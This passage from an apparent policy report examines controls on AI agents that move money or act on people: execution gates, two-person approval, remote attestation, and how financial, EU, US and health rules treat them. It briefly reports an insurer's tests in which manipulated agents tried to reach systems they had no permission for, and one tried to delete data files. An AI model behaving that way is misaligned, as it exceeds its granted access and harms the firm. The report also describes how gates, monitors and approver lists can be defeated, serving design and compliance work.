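The treasury example is stricter than all four designs because it always requires two people and an attested runtime. A supplier could follow any of the designs and sell a gate that requires neither, so a buyer needs to read both the gate's description and the policy it enforces. None of the four reports a test in which real people approved orders from an agent running on attested hardware, so there is no direct evidence yet of how well the two controls work together.

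### When the gate itself fails

The gate is a new single point of failure. If it stops working, the bank's payments stop too. An intruder who controls it can skip every check and pay anyone. Das warns that it becomes "a high-value security component" and needs to be protected as one.

A gate that blocks anything it cannot verify depends on every service that supplies evidence, so outages matter more. Suppose the gate, the verifier, the supplier list and the log are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently. All four would be available at once only 98% of the time, leaving the bank unable to make payments for 29 minutes a day on average. Queuing orders makes this tolerable for most supplier payments, provided the approvals do not expire in the meantime.

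Backup gates reduce outages but can cause double payments. If two gates keep separate lists of used permissions, both might pay the same order. They need one shared record, or a procedure for agreeing on which permissions remain unused. Rhodes and Kang limit their guarantees to one logical gateway and leave designs with several gateways that vote to future work.

Such a design could use a threshold signature, with the payment key split among three gates so that any two can sign. Each gate would check the evidence itself. If each were available 99.5% of the time, the system would be unable to sign for about six seconds a day on average, compared with seven minutes for a single gate. An intruder would also have to take over two gates to steal money. However, a flaw in software shared by all three could let an intruder take them over at once. Running different software on each gate would reduce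 this risk but cost more to build and maintain.

The bank can also protect the credential from the gate's own administrators. It can release the payment key only to a gate that passes remote attestation, just as a key service can withhold the key to a model's weights. Alternatively, it can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing its keys. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder in the gate could still get the device to sign a fraudulent payment, so the device needs to check the managers' signatures itself before it signs.

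Das's proposal divides the gate into two components for a similar reason, but it is inconsistent about which one checks the approvals. In the pseudocode, the first component checks them and issues a signed permission, which the second verifies. In the biometric example, the second component checks the approvals as well. This is safer because otherwise an intruder who controls the first component could authorize actions that nobody approved.

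The policy needs protection too, since anyone who can edit it can remove the approval requirement. Wu and colleagues divide it into a root policy and an operational policy, and an action must satisfy both. In their example, the root policy limits transfers to 10,000 and the operational policy to 9,000. If an intruder raises the operational limit to 50,000, the root limit still applies. This protects the bank only if the staff who manage daily operations can't change the root policy. The bank could require two people to approve any change to the root policy.

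An intruder who controls the gate may leave his payments out of the log. The bank can detect this by having another department compare the log with the payment network's statement every few minutes. Any payment without a log entry would be a reason to suspend the credential.

During a long outage, staff may still need to pay salaries or urgent bills. They would need a credential that works without the gate, which would create a second way to move money. The bank could store the credential in a safe that no one person can open, as the Air Force does with critical weapon components, and replace it after each use.

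## What do financial rules and guidance ask for?

Regulators currently require only parts of the treasury gate described above. The EU's binding rules on digital resilience do not prescribe either two approvals for an AI agent's payment or remote attestation of the agent's software. In June 2026 the FSB listed dual authorisation among the controls for agents that move money, but its recommendations are voluntary.

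What happens to a bank that ignores a document depends on the document's legal force:

- A binding rule is a law, or a rule that a regulator makes under a law. A firm that breaks it can face fines or other sanctions.
- Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor expects or regards as good practice. Departing from it is not an offence in itself, but the supervisor may take it into account when judging how well a firm manages its risks.
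- Voluntary recommendations and industry proposals carry no penalty unless a regulator or a contract adopts them.

The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, and under its charter its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Its voluntary recommendations can still matter to a bank because national supervisors help write them. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, predicts that the recommendations will influence supervisory practice. If so, a bank could first encounter them when an examiner asks about them.

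### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared as a consultation draft on 10 June. It sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the tenth covers human oversight. For agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money, the FSB lists three controls:

- "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value";
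- limits on agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction;
- audit trails of what the agents did.

Because of the "or" in the first control, a bank that had one manager approve a transfer of 5 million euros would have done what the draft describes. The FSB also lets each firm set the threshold, so a bank that chose 10 million euros could let the same transfer through without any approval. The FSB expects more robust practices from large, complex and highly connected firms, which would make such a threshold hard for a major bank to defend, but it gives no figures.

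The second control resembles an execution gate because both keep the agent away from the payment network, but they differ in who sends the money. In the treasury example, two managers sign the order and a program then pays it. It is unclear whether this is what the FSB meant by "human intermediation for execution". To be safe, a bank could have the second manager release the payment personally, as the checker does in the procedure Kayhan describes for Citi's customers.

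A value threshold misses actions that move no money, such as changing a supplier's account number. The draft separately says that firms can define actions an agent may never take and actions that need a person's approval, including high-risk actions and steps outside the scope people originally gave the agent. Under this wording, a bank could require approval for every change to a supplier's bank details, whatever the size of the next payment.

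The FSB describes several forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed. The FSB's example is approving a health insurance claim. With a human on the loop, people step in only periodically or when needed, for instance when the AI reports low confidence in its answer. A kill switch lets people halt the system or move it gradually from autonomous to human operation. For the payment agent, the bank might use a human in the loop for large transfers, a human on the loop for small ones, and a kill switch for both.

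None of these forms needs more than one person. The FSB puts more weight on the quality of oversight, which it calls meaningful only if the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and assigning monitoring to people who did not design or develop the system. Assigning monitoring this way is a form of separation of duties, but it applies to the system as a whole and not to each payment.

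### Rubber-stamping

The draft would also have firms look for signs that oversight has stopped working. They would investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping, and when people override an agent very often, which may mean its goals are wrong.

Approval rates alone are a weak test of whether overseers are effective. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payment orders, of which 10 are bad. A careful approver who accepts every good order and catches nine of the bad ones approves 99.1% of the orders, while a colleague who reads nothing approves 100%, so the two would look almost the same in a monthly report. Planting harmless test orders, as described earlier, would tell them apart. The FSB asks firms to assess their overseers' effectiveness but does not prescribe such a test.

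### The draft on security

The FSB does not list remote attestation among the cyber-security measures in the draft, but attestation would make some of those measures easier to carry out.

Dynamic identity and access management lets software grant, change or withdraw permissions in real time according to context, such as the user's behaviour and location and the security of the device. A verifier's result is evidence about the device's security. If the payment agent's machine failed its check at 11:00, the bank could withdraw the agent's access to supplier data at once instead of waiting for it to submit an order.

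Financial guidance also asks for due diligence on outside suppliers. The FSB wants firms to consider how much human oversight there will be when a supplier deploys a new version of a model. A bank that relies on notices of new versions has to trust the supplier to send them. With a measurement of the weights, the bank could detect a change itself, if the supplier runs the model in an environment that supports attestation.

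Faster patching would make attestation harder to operate. The FSB warns that advanced AI can find software flaws more quickly and in greater numbers, so firms may have to install updates sooner. Every update changes the hash, so a bank that moved from monthly to weekly updates would have to approve new reference values 52 times a year instead of 12. If its staff fell behind, the gate would block orders from machines that were up to date.

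The draft also recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, a login that requires more than one kind of proof and that a fake website cannot capture. This is different from dual control, which requires approval from two people, so a manager who enters a password and then touches a security key still counts as one approver.

An intruder could defeat a two-person rule by creating both approvers. The draft describes a 2026 scenario from the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of public authorities and financial firms that keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios for firms to practise with. In this scenario, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses these for theft, fraud and unauthorised transactions. If two of the invented employees have the right to approve payments, the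 gate will receive two valid signatures that appear to come from different people. The bank therefore has to protect the creation of approvers at least as well as the payments they approve, for example by requiring two existing approvers to admit a new one.

### What changed in the final report

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026, after a consultation that drew responses from GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, and many others. The report still has 12 practices, and they remain voluntary. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The report includes a case from a large life insurance company, whose tests showed that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use.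 One agent tried to delete data files.

The main change for approvals, as CNA reports, is the advice mentioned earlier to set risk-based triggers for human approval. The FSB also now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. These triggers can depend on more than the amount. The bank might require approval when the payee is new, when the account number changed in the past month, or when the order falls outside the task that staff gave the agent. A 6,000-euro order to a new account could then need approval even if a 60,000-euro order to a supplier of ten years did not. As CNA reports it, the advice does not call for a second approver.

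It is unclear whether the final October report kept the June draft's wording on dual authorisation. CNA, DIGIT and PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) mention neither dual authorisation nor rubber-stamping in their accounts of the final report. Short news articles leave out most of a long document, so these omissions are not evidence that the FSB removed either passage. A supplier that claims the FSB recommends dual authorisation should be able to cite the October text, since the June draft has been superseded.

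The FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" advice mentioned earlier, which asked firms to adapt their human-resources controls to agents. The phrase could have weakened multi-party control, because a bank that thinks of its agent as an employee might count it as one of the two people who approve a payment. The replacement wording gives banks less justification for doing so.

The final report also warns, as quoted by PYMNTS, that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". This matters for attestation because an agent that the bank's security staff approved in January may have changed by June. The remedies described earlier for the tool list, fixing it or measuring it again after each change, would also work for the prompt.

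### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has so far relied on its existing rules. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, which propose no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The good practices include human oversight that is more than a box-ticking exercise and clear routes for raising problems. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and their staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when risks emerged.

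More specific requirements may follow. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agentic finance, in which AI systems act on a customer's behalf. The framework is meant to cover the agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and execution. Approval by several people would fit under delegated authority or execution, and attestation could support the part on identity, but the FCA has not said it will ask for either.

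The FCA will also apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. This could give firms a reason to keep a log like the one in the treasury example. If a gate blocks an order because someone changed the payee after approval, the bank avoids a loss but may have to report a near miss. The signed records would show what the agent proposed, what the managers approved and where the two differed.

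Most British firms may not need an execution gate yet. Legal 500 reports that in a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These results describe only the firms that took part. The number of firms with agents that act alone could rise quickly, since the FCA's testing programmes have received applications for several agentic payment pilots.

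Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers board oversight, an inventory of a firm's AI systems, an assessment of how much each system matters, and controls throughout its life. The guidelines would count as supervisory guidance, because MAS does not treat a breach of its guidelines as an offence but can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

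*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a July 2026 paper from Singapore, covers controls that operate while an agent is working, which is when an execution gate acts. The paper is not a supervisory expectation, so a Singaporean bank can use it as a source of designs but would be wrong to tell its board that the regulator requires them.

### The United States

Until 2026 the main American guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. It asked banks to submit their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who were independent enough to be objective. This separated the people who built a model from those who tested it. The check applied to the model before and during its use, and a bank could satisfy it fully without anyone approving individual transactions.

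SR 26-2 replaced that letter in April 2026 and leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope. It can cover a statistical model that estimates whether borrowers will repay, but not an agent that uses a language model to prepare payments. A bank therefore cannot cite SR 26-2 as evidence that the Federal Reserve expects dual approval or attestation for such an agent. The bank's ordinary legal duties to its customers and supervisors still apply if the agent sends money to the wrong person.

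For brokerage firms, the closest text is the 2026 oversight report of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's rules bind its member firms and require each one to supervise its business. The annual report describes what FINRA's examiners have seen and what firms may want to consider, but it creates no new duties.

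In its December 2025 report, FINRA lists risks of AI agents, including that they may act without a person's approval, go beyond the authority their user meant to give them, or take chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions, how to monitor their access to systems and data, and how to restrict what they can do.

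A firm could follow these suggestions with a gate that has two approvers, a gate that has one, or an agent that cannot trade at all. FINRA does not name dual authorisation or remote attestation as a control for agents. A broker still cannot ignore the passage, because an agent that places unauthorised trades could put the firm in breach of the binding rule on supervision.

### Does DORA require protection of data in use?

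The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation on the computer systems of banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and is binding in every member state. Sellers of TEEs are partly right when they claim that DORA requires firms to protect data in use, meaning data that a computer is currently processing.

Companies have long encrypted data at rest, such as files on a disk, and data in transit over a network. But an ordinary computer decrypts data in memory to work with it, and an administrator or intruder with enough access can read it there. A TEE prevents much of this exposure.

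Article 9 of DORA requires firms to have security policies and tools that aim to maintain high standards of confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability for data "at rest, in use or in transit". The article therefore covers data in use, but it leaves open how firms should pursue these standards and does not mention TEEs.

Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the technical standard that supplements the Act and is equally binding, sets out the details. Article 6 requires a firm to have an encryption policy based on a classification of its data and an assessment of its risks. The policy must provide for encryption of data at rest and in transit, but for encryption of data in use only "where necessary". If encrypting data in use is not possible, the firm must process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures.

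For the payment agent, a bank would apply this in steps:

1. It classifies the data that the agent handles, such as invoices, account numbers and customers' names.
2. It assesses the risks while the agent is processing them. On a rented cloud machine, for example, the cloud company's staff might be able to read the memory.
3. It decides whether encryption in use is necessary. If it is not, the bank records this in its policy and relies on its other controls.
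4. If encryption is necessary and possible, the bank uses it.
5. If encryption is necessary but impossible, the bank uses a separated and protected environment or an equivalent measure.

A TEE with encrypted memory could satisfy the fourth step and resembles the environment in the fifth, but it is not the only way to comply. A bank that runs the agent in its own data centre, on a machine that only a few vetted staff can reach, might conclude at the third step that it does not need to encrypt data in use. Its supervisor could disagree, but would be disputing the bank's risk assessment rather than the lack of a TEE.

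The exception for cases where encryption is impossible may become harder to use. A few years ago, a bank could fairly have argued that no graphics processor could run a large language model with its memory protected. Such processors are now sold and, as described earlier, can run with little loss of speed. A bank that considers encryption necessary can still cite cost or its supplier's limits, but it will need to give a fuller explanation.

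Neither the Act nor the technical standard mentions remote attestation. A bank that uses a TEE to comply still has a good practical reason to ask for it, because otherwise the bank must rely on the cloud company's assurance that the protection is switched on. But this is an inference from the rule's purpose, and a supervisor might also accept a contract or an inspection.

Protecting data in use also has a different purpose from checking the agent. Suppose an intruder replaces the payment agent with an altered version and starts it inside a genuine TEE. The encrypted memory prevents the cloud company from reading the invoices, but the intruder's program can still read them. Only a comparison with the reference value would reveal the change. DORA's general integrity requirement supports some check of this kind, but it does not specify a cryptographic one.

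On multi-party control, the technical standard requires firms to separate duties in two areas that affect an agent. The people who approve a change to a computer system must be independent of those who request it and those who carry it out, so a developer could not raise the payment agent's limits and approve the new version herself. Firms must also divide access rights so that nobody holds a combination that would let them get round the controls. For the treasury gate, this is a reason not to let one employee both edit the supplier list and approve payments.

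Both requirements concern who can change or use the system. DORA does not set a number of approvers for a payment or a value above which a second approver is required. The EU AI Act has its own human oversight rules, which apply alongside DORA when a financial firm's system falls under both.

### The instruments compared

In the table, "dual approval" means that two people approve an individual action by an AI agent, and "attestation" means remote attestation of the software the agent runs on.

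| Instrument | Legal force | Dual approval | Attestation | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Binding in the EU | Not required, but changes to systems need an independent approver | Not named, though it can support the protection of data in use | Neither |
| FSB draft, June 2026 | Voluntary, now superseded | Listed as an alternative to a single human approval, above a value each firm chooses | Not among the listed security measures | Dual approval, as an option |
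| FSB final report, October 2026 | Voluntary | Approval at risk-based triggers; news accounts do not mention a second approver | Not mentioned in news accounts | Unconfirmed for both |
| SR 26-2, April 2026 | US supervisory guidance | Agentic AI is out of scope | Agentic AI is out of scope | Neither |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Not binding, but FINRA's supervision rule is | Firms consider where a person should review an agent's work | Not named | Neither |

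## What do rules for government, health and biometric identification require?

The financial rules leave the number of approvers to each firm. The EU's AI Act sets a number in one case, when AI is used to identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The European Commission's *Article 14* bars the organisation using such a system from acting on an identification, or making a decision based on it, until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule is binding law, but it does not apply until December 2027.

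### Two people for one face

The rule, in Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification systems, which the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III. These systems compare, for example, faces filmed by a camera with a database of photographs, typically without the active involvement of the people filmed. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

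Suppose a football stadium compares visitors' faces with photographs of 200 banned fans, and data protection law allows this. When the system reports a match, the stewards cannot turn the visitor away until two competent people have each checked the match.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* explains that two people are required because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. (Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own.) The two people can come from one organisation or several, and one of them can be the system's operator. The stadium therefore needs only one colleague besides the operator.

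If 50,000 people attend a stadium event and the system wrongly flags one innocent visitor in 1,000, there will be 50 false matches. A single reviewer who wrongly confirms 10% of these would turn away five innocent people. Two independent reviewers with the same error rate would turn away an average of one innocent person every two events. If they shared 30% of their mistakes, as in the earlier calculation, they would turn away nearly two per event. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the meaning of "separately" matters, and the Act does not define it. A check might satisfy the wording even if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and is influenced by it, like the nurses in the study of medicine checks.

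The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate for that use. A border agency in a country with no such law would still need two people. Where the exception applies, it removes the second check in areas where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The Act also generally requires police to get permission from a court or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in public places. Police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone. The court or authority approves the search but does not check the match, so its permission does not protect an innocent person whose face resembles a suspect's. The two reviewers in Article 14(5) check the match.

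### When the rule starts

The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed it. The law was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices (Council of the EU, 2026).

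Systems already in service by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A private stadium that installed a system in November 2027 and never changed its design might therefore never have to use two reviewers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Relying on an output and approving an action

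Article 14(5) governs reliance on an AI system's output. In the treasury example, two managers approved a payment with a fixed amount and payee, whereas the stadium's reviewers confirm only that two pictures show the same person.

Suppose an AI agent then cancels the visitor's season ticket and sends his name to every other club in the league. Article 14(5) would prohibit both steps until two people had confirmed the match, because it covers any action the stadium takes on the basis of the identification. Once they had confirmed it, the article would not require anyone to approve either step. An execution gate could enforce the prohibition by holding the agent's requests until it had both confirmations, as in Das's biometric example.

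The rest of Article 14 covers high-risk systems in general. Providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed, must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their outputs and stop them safely. None of these duties requires a second person. Even these duties would usually not apply to an agent that pays suppliers, because paying suppliers is not one of the uses in Annex III.

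### Does the AI Act require protection of data in use?

Forough and colleagues claim that Articles 9 and 17 explicitly require high-risk AI systems to protect data in use, but the articles do not support this.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The article does not mention data in use, encryption or attestation.

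Risk management could still lead a provider to use a TEE. For example, the provider of a system that screens job applicants on rented machines might find that the cloud company's staff could read applicants' details in memory. Article 9 would then require the provider to reduce this risk through design as far as technically feasible. The provider could encrypt the memory, remove the names before uploading the data, or run the system on its own machines.

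The European Commission's *Article 17* requires providers to have a documented quality management system. Its item on data covers collection, labelling, storage and other operations carried out before the system goes on the market and for the purpose of putting it there, so it doesn't cover an applicant's CV that the system reads a year after launch. The European standard EN 18286, published in July 2026, gives providers a framework for Article 17, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Following a standard is voluntary, and under the Act it creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

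The European Commission's *Article 15* is a better legal argument for attestation. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses and change how the systems work. Providers must also address attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. If an intruder replaces the screening model with one that rejects older applicants, measuring the weights will reveal the change.

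Attestation addresses only some of the attacks in Article 15. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, so the model already contains the fault when the provider records its reference value. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the model err, and it leaves the software unchanged. The article also lets providers choose technical measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider could rely on strict access controls and signed updates instead of attestation.

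*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. One uncertainty is who counts as an unauthorised third party. An outside hacker clearly does, but a dishonest employee with legitimate access to the server may not, even though attestation may be meant to catch such an employee.

None of these articles mentions remote attestation or TEEs. A supplier can fairly claim that attestation helps a provider meet Article 15, but not that the AI Act requires it.

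### High-impact AI in the US government

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main US rules for civilian agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, and it does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

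AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, under the definition quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order with Requirements*. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists civil rights, privacy, access to education, housing, credit and jobs, and health and safety among the areas covered.

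For high-impact AI, agencies have to follow these minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely impact, with an independent review inside the agency;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
- give affected people a way to appeal;
- consult users and the public.

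The independent review separates the people who build a system from those who check it. But the memorandum does not require two people to approve an individual decision, and the practices do not include remote attestation. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

M-25-21 still applied in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained how it affects hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM's memo says that if an official studies an applicant's documents independently and decides on that basis, an AI-written summary is generally not the principal basis for the decision, so the use is not high-impact. If the official just approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact, and the agency must follow the minimum practices or ask its chief AI officer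 for a waiver.

This test gives agencies a reason to overstate how carefully their staff review applications, because claiming independent review exempts them from the minimum practices. Adding a second approver would not change the classification if neither approver opened the file. Approval timestamps can reveal inadequate review. An official who approves 300 candidates in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, too little time to read a federal job application.

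### Dual authorisation and attestation in NIST's catalogue

NIST's *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use, includes both multi-party control and attestation. Control AC-3(2) requires a system to enforce dual authorisation for the privileged commands or other actions that the organisation lists. An agency could list "any order by an AI agent to stop a person's benefits", and the system would then have to block such an order until two authorised people had approved it.

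NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for two of them to plan a fraud together. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An agent that shuts a valve during a chemical leak would be a poor candidate for dual authorisation.

IA-3(4), on device attestation, covers identifying a device by its configuration and known operating state, which can be determined with a cryptographic hash. NIST links this to careful management of updates.

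Both controls, AC-3(2) and IA-3(4), are optional. Agencies choose a starting set of controls, called a baseline, according to whether a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and none of the three baselines includes either control. These impact levels are separate from M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI. An agency could therefore comply with M-25-21 and apply the high baseline to its benefits agent without requiring two approvals or attestation for any order the agent gives.

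NIST could change this through its planned overlays for AI. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by adding, removing or explaining controls. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single AI agents and one for multi-agent systems. The paper describes these uses but does not prescribe controls for them, so it is not evidence that NIST wants AC-3(2) for agents. A discussion draft from January 2026 dealt with predictive AI, such as models that score applications, but drafts do not bind agencies.

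### Second checks in health care

In US hospitals, the requirement that a second nurse check high-risk medicines usually comes from the hospital's own policy or a professional standard. Federal conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) require staff to give medicines according to the law, the prescriber's orders and accepted standards of practice, but they set no general rule requiring a second person to check.

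The American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Oncology Nursing Society have a more specific standard for chemotherapy, which calls for two qualified people to verify details such as the drug, dose and infusion rate before a patient receives the drug. The standard is voluntary unless a hospital, an insurer or a state adopts it. The evidence that such checks reduce errors is weak, partly because nurses rarely do them independently.

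US law is stricter about controlled drugs, such as strong opioids, but its two-person rules apply to steps other than signing the prescription. When a clinic destroys its stock of these drugs on site, two employees must watch. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also requires two people to control who can sign electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs. One person enters a doctor's permission to sign, and a second, who must be registered with the DEA, confirms it with a two-factor login. The doctor then signs each prescription alone.

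This DEA rule protects the list of approvers, and a bank's payment gate needs the same protection. A hospital could apply the rule to an AI system by requiring two people to agree before the system is given permission to change doses.

No regulator appears to have extended a second-person check to AI that prescribes or adjusts treatment. Existing checks may still catch some of its errors. If an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose, two people at the bedside verify it as they would a doctor's order. But an AI system that changes the infusion rate an hour later could bypass this check, unless the hospital treats the change as a new order.

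Automated insulin pumps show why regulators may not want a person to approve every adjustment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for software that calculates doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. A controller that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, including while the patient sleeps. For these devices, the FDA relies on requirements for design, testing and labelling instead of a second person's approval of each dose. The software usually follows a narrow, well-tested method, so its regulatory approval is weak evidence for approving a language model that can prescribe many drugs.

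Utah allowed a broader use in January 2026, when it let Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines, excluding controlled drugs. Under the terms reported at launch, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions on its own. The doctors' approvals therefore served as a trial of the system. Even if they found no mistakes in 250 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

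In the EU, AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment will come under the AI Act's high-risk rules in August 2028. Human oversight will then be compulsory, but the two-person rule in Article 14(5) will not apply to treatment decisions.

### Approval records and attestation results as evidence

The stadium could keep a record like this for each match (the details are illustrative):

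```
Match        M-2291, camera 14, 19:42:10
Image        hash of the visitor's image
Database     banned fans, version 88, entry 0173
Reviewer 1   K. Maes, confirmed 19:43:02
Reviewer 2   L. Peeters, confirmed 19:43:40
Runtime      version 6.1, alert threshold 0.90,
             measurements match reference values
Action       entry refused, 19:44:15
```

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to cover at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The record above covers most of these, and the stadium would log the start and end times separately. It would also need to keep the image, because a hash can confirm that an image is unchanged but cannot recreate it.

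Under *Recital 73*, automatically logging the separate verifications could be sufficient. The two signatures show that both people answered before the stadium acted. The attestation result also provides evidence, which the Act does not require, that the stadium used the tested version of the software at the tested alert threshold. If someone had lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 to catch more banned fans, the system would have flagged more innocent visitors, and the measurement of the settings would have changed.

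The same types of evidence help with other duties, but to different degrees:

| Duty | What approval records can show | What attestation can show | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two named people confirmed the match before the action | Which software and threshold produced the match | Proof of competence and training, and evidence of separate checks |
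| AI Act, Article 15 | Who approved changes to the system | The measured software and weights matched the approved versions | Tests against attacks that leave the software unchanged |
| M-25-21 | Who reviewed the case, when, and which files they opened | Whether staff used the authorised version of the tool | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a route for appeals |
| NIST AC-3(2) | Two authorised people approved the exact command | Whether the gate was running the approved rule | Evidence that no other route could carry out the command |

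US agencies also have to decide how long to keep this material. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an output or audit trail may become a federal record if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision, though using an AI platform does not in itself create one. If an agent's order stops a person's benefits, the agency should therefore expect the approvals behind the order to count as records, which it may delete only under an approved schedule. The attestation result probably counts too if the gate used it to release the order.

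According to Forough and colleagues, neither regulators nor researchers have specified a standard package of attestation evidence, so an organisation cannot assume that a regulator will accept the format it chooses. A hash also means little to an inspector without the list of approved versions and the test report for each. The organisation would need to keep those documents for as long as it keeps the logs, and show who approved each version.

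Even complete records can't show that a decision was lawful. Suppose the visitor at the stadium is the man in entry 0173, but his ban expired last month and nobody removed his photograph. Both reviewers correctly confirm the match, the software passes attestation, and the stadium turns away someone who is entitled to enter. Checking that the ban was still in force would have prevented this. For example, the gate could require a current statement from the office that issues bans, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design.

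## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

In the stadium example, the software passed attestation, but the stadium still turned away a man who was entitled to enter. A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware signed measurements that match the reference values. A regulator usually wants to rely on broader claims. The table lists seven of these for the bank's payment agent, starting with the narrowest.

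| Claim | What attestation can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded the approved code | A signed measurement matches the reference value | Whether the approved code has flaws |
| The code is still unchanged | The machine signed recently, and the TEE keeps the computer's operator out of its memory | A measurement of the program as it runs now, since an intruder may have exploited a flaw after it started |
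| The approved weights produced the answer | Measured software hashed the weights and signed that hash together with the question and the answer | How the developer trained the model, and how it behaves |
| The inputs were genuine | A signed hash identifies the invoice that the agent read | Who wrote the invoice, and whether it is true |
| The outside tools behaved properly | A tool with its own TEE can supply its own measurement | Whether the tool's answer was right, and what it did with the bank's data |
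| Someone had authorised the sequence of actions | Nothing directly, but an attested monitor can sign a record of what the agent did | A correct statement of what people had authorised |
| The system is safe | The machine ran the version that somebody tested | Whether the tests were good enough, and what counts as safe |

Attestation is strong evidence of what the machine loaded and weaker evidence of what happened to the code and weights afterwards. Most of the evidence about inputs, outside tools, authority to act and safety has to come from elsewhere. Rhodes and Kang write that even an attested program "can still take an unauthorized sequence of actions".

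Knowing an agent's code reveals little about its actions because, as Forough and colleagues point out, the language model chooses which tools to call, and its choice depends on text that outsiders may have written.

### How approved software can still do harm

Suppose the approved version of the payment agent ignores decimal commas. It reads a German invoice for 1.250,00 euros (1,250 euros) as 125,000 euros. Every machine running this version still passes attestation. The measurements help only after someone discovers the flaw, when they show which machines have it and which payments to recheck.

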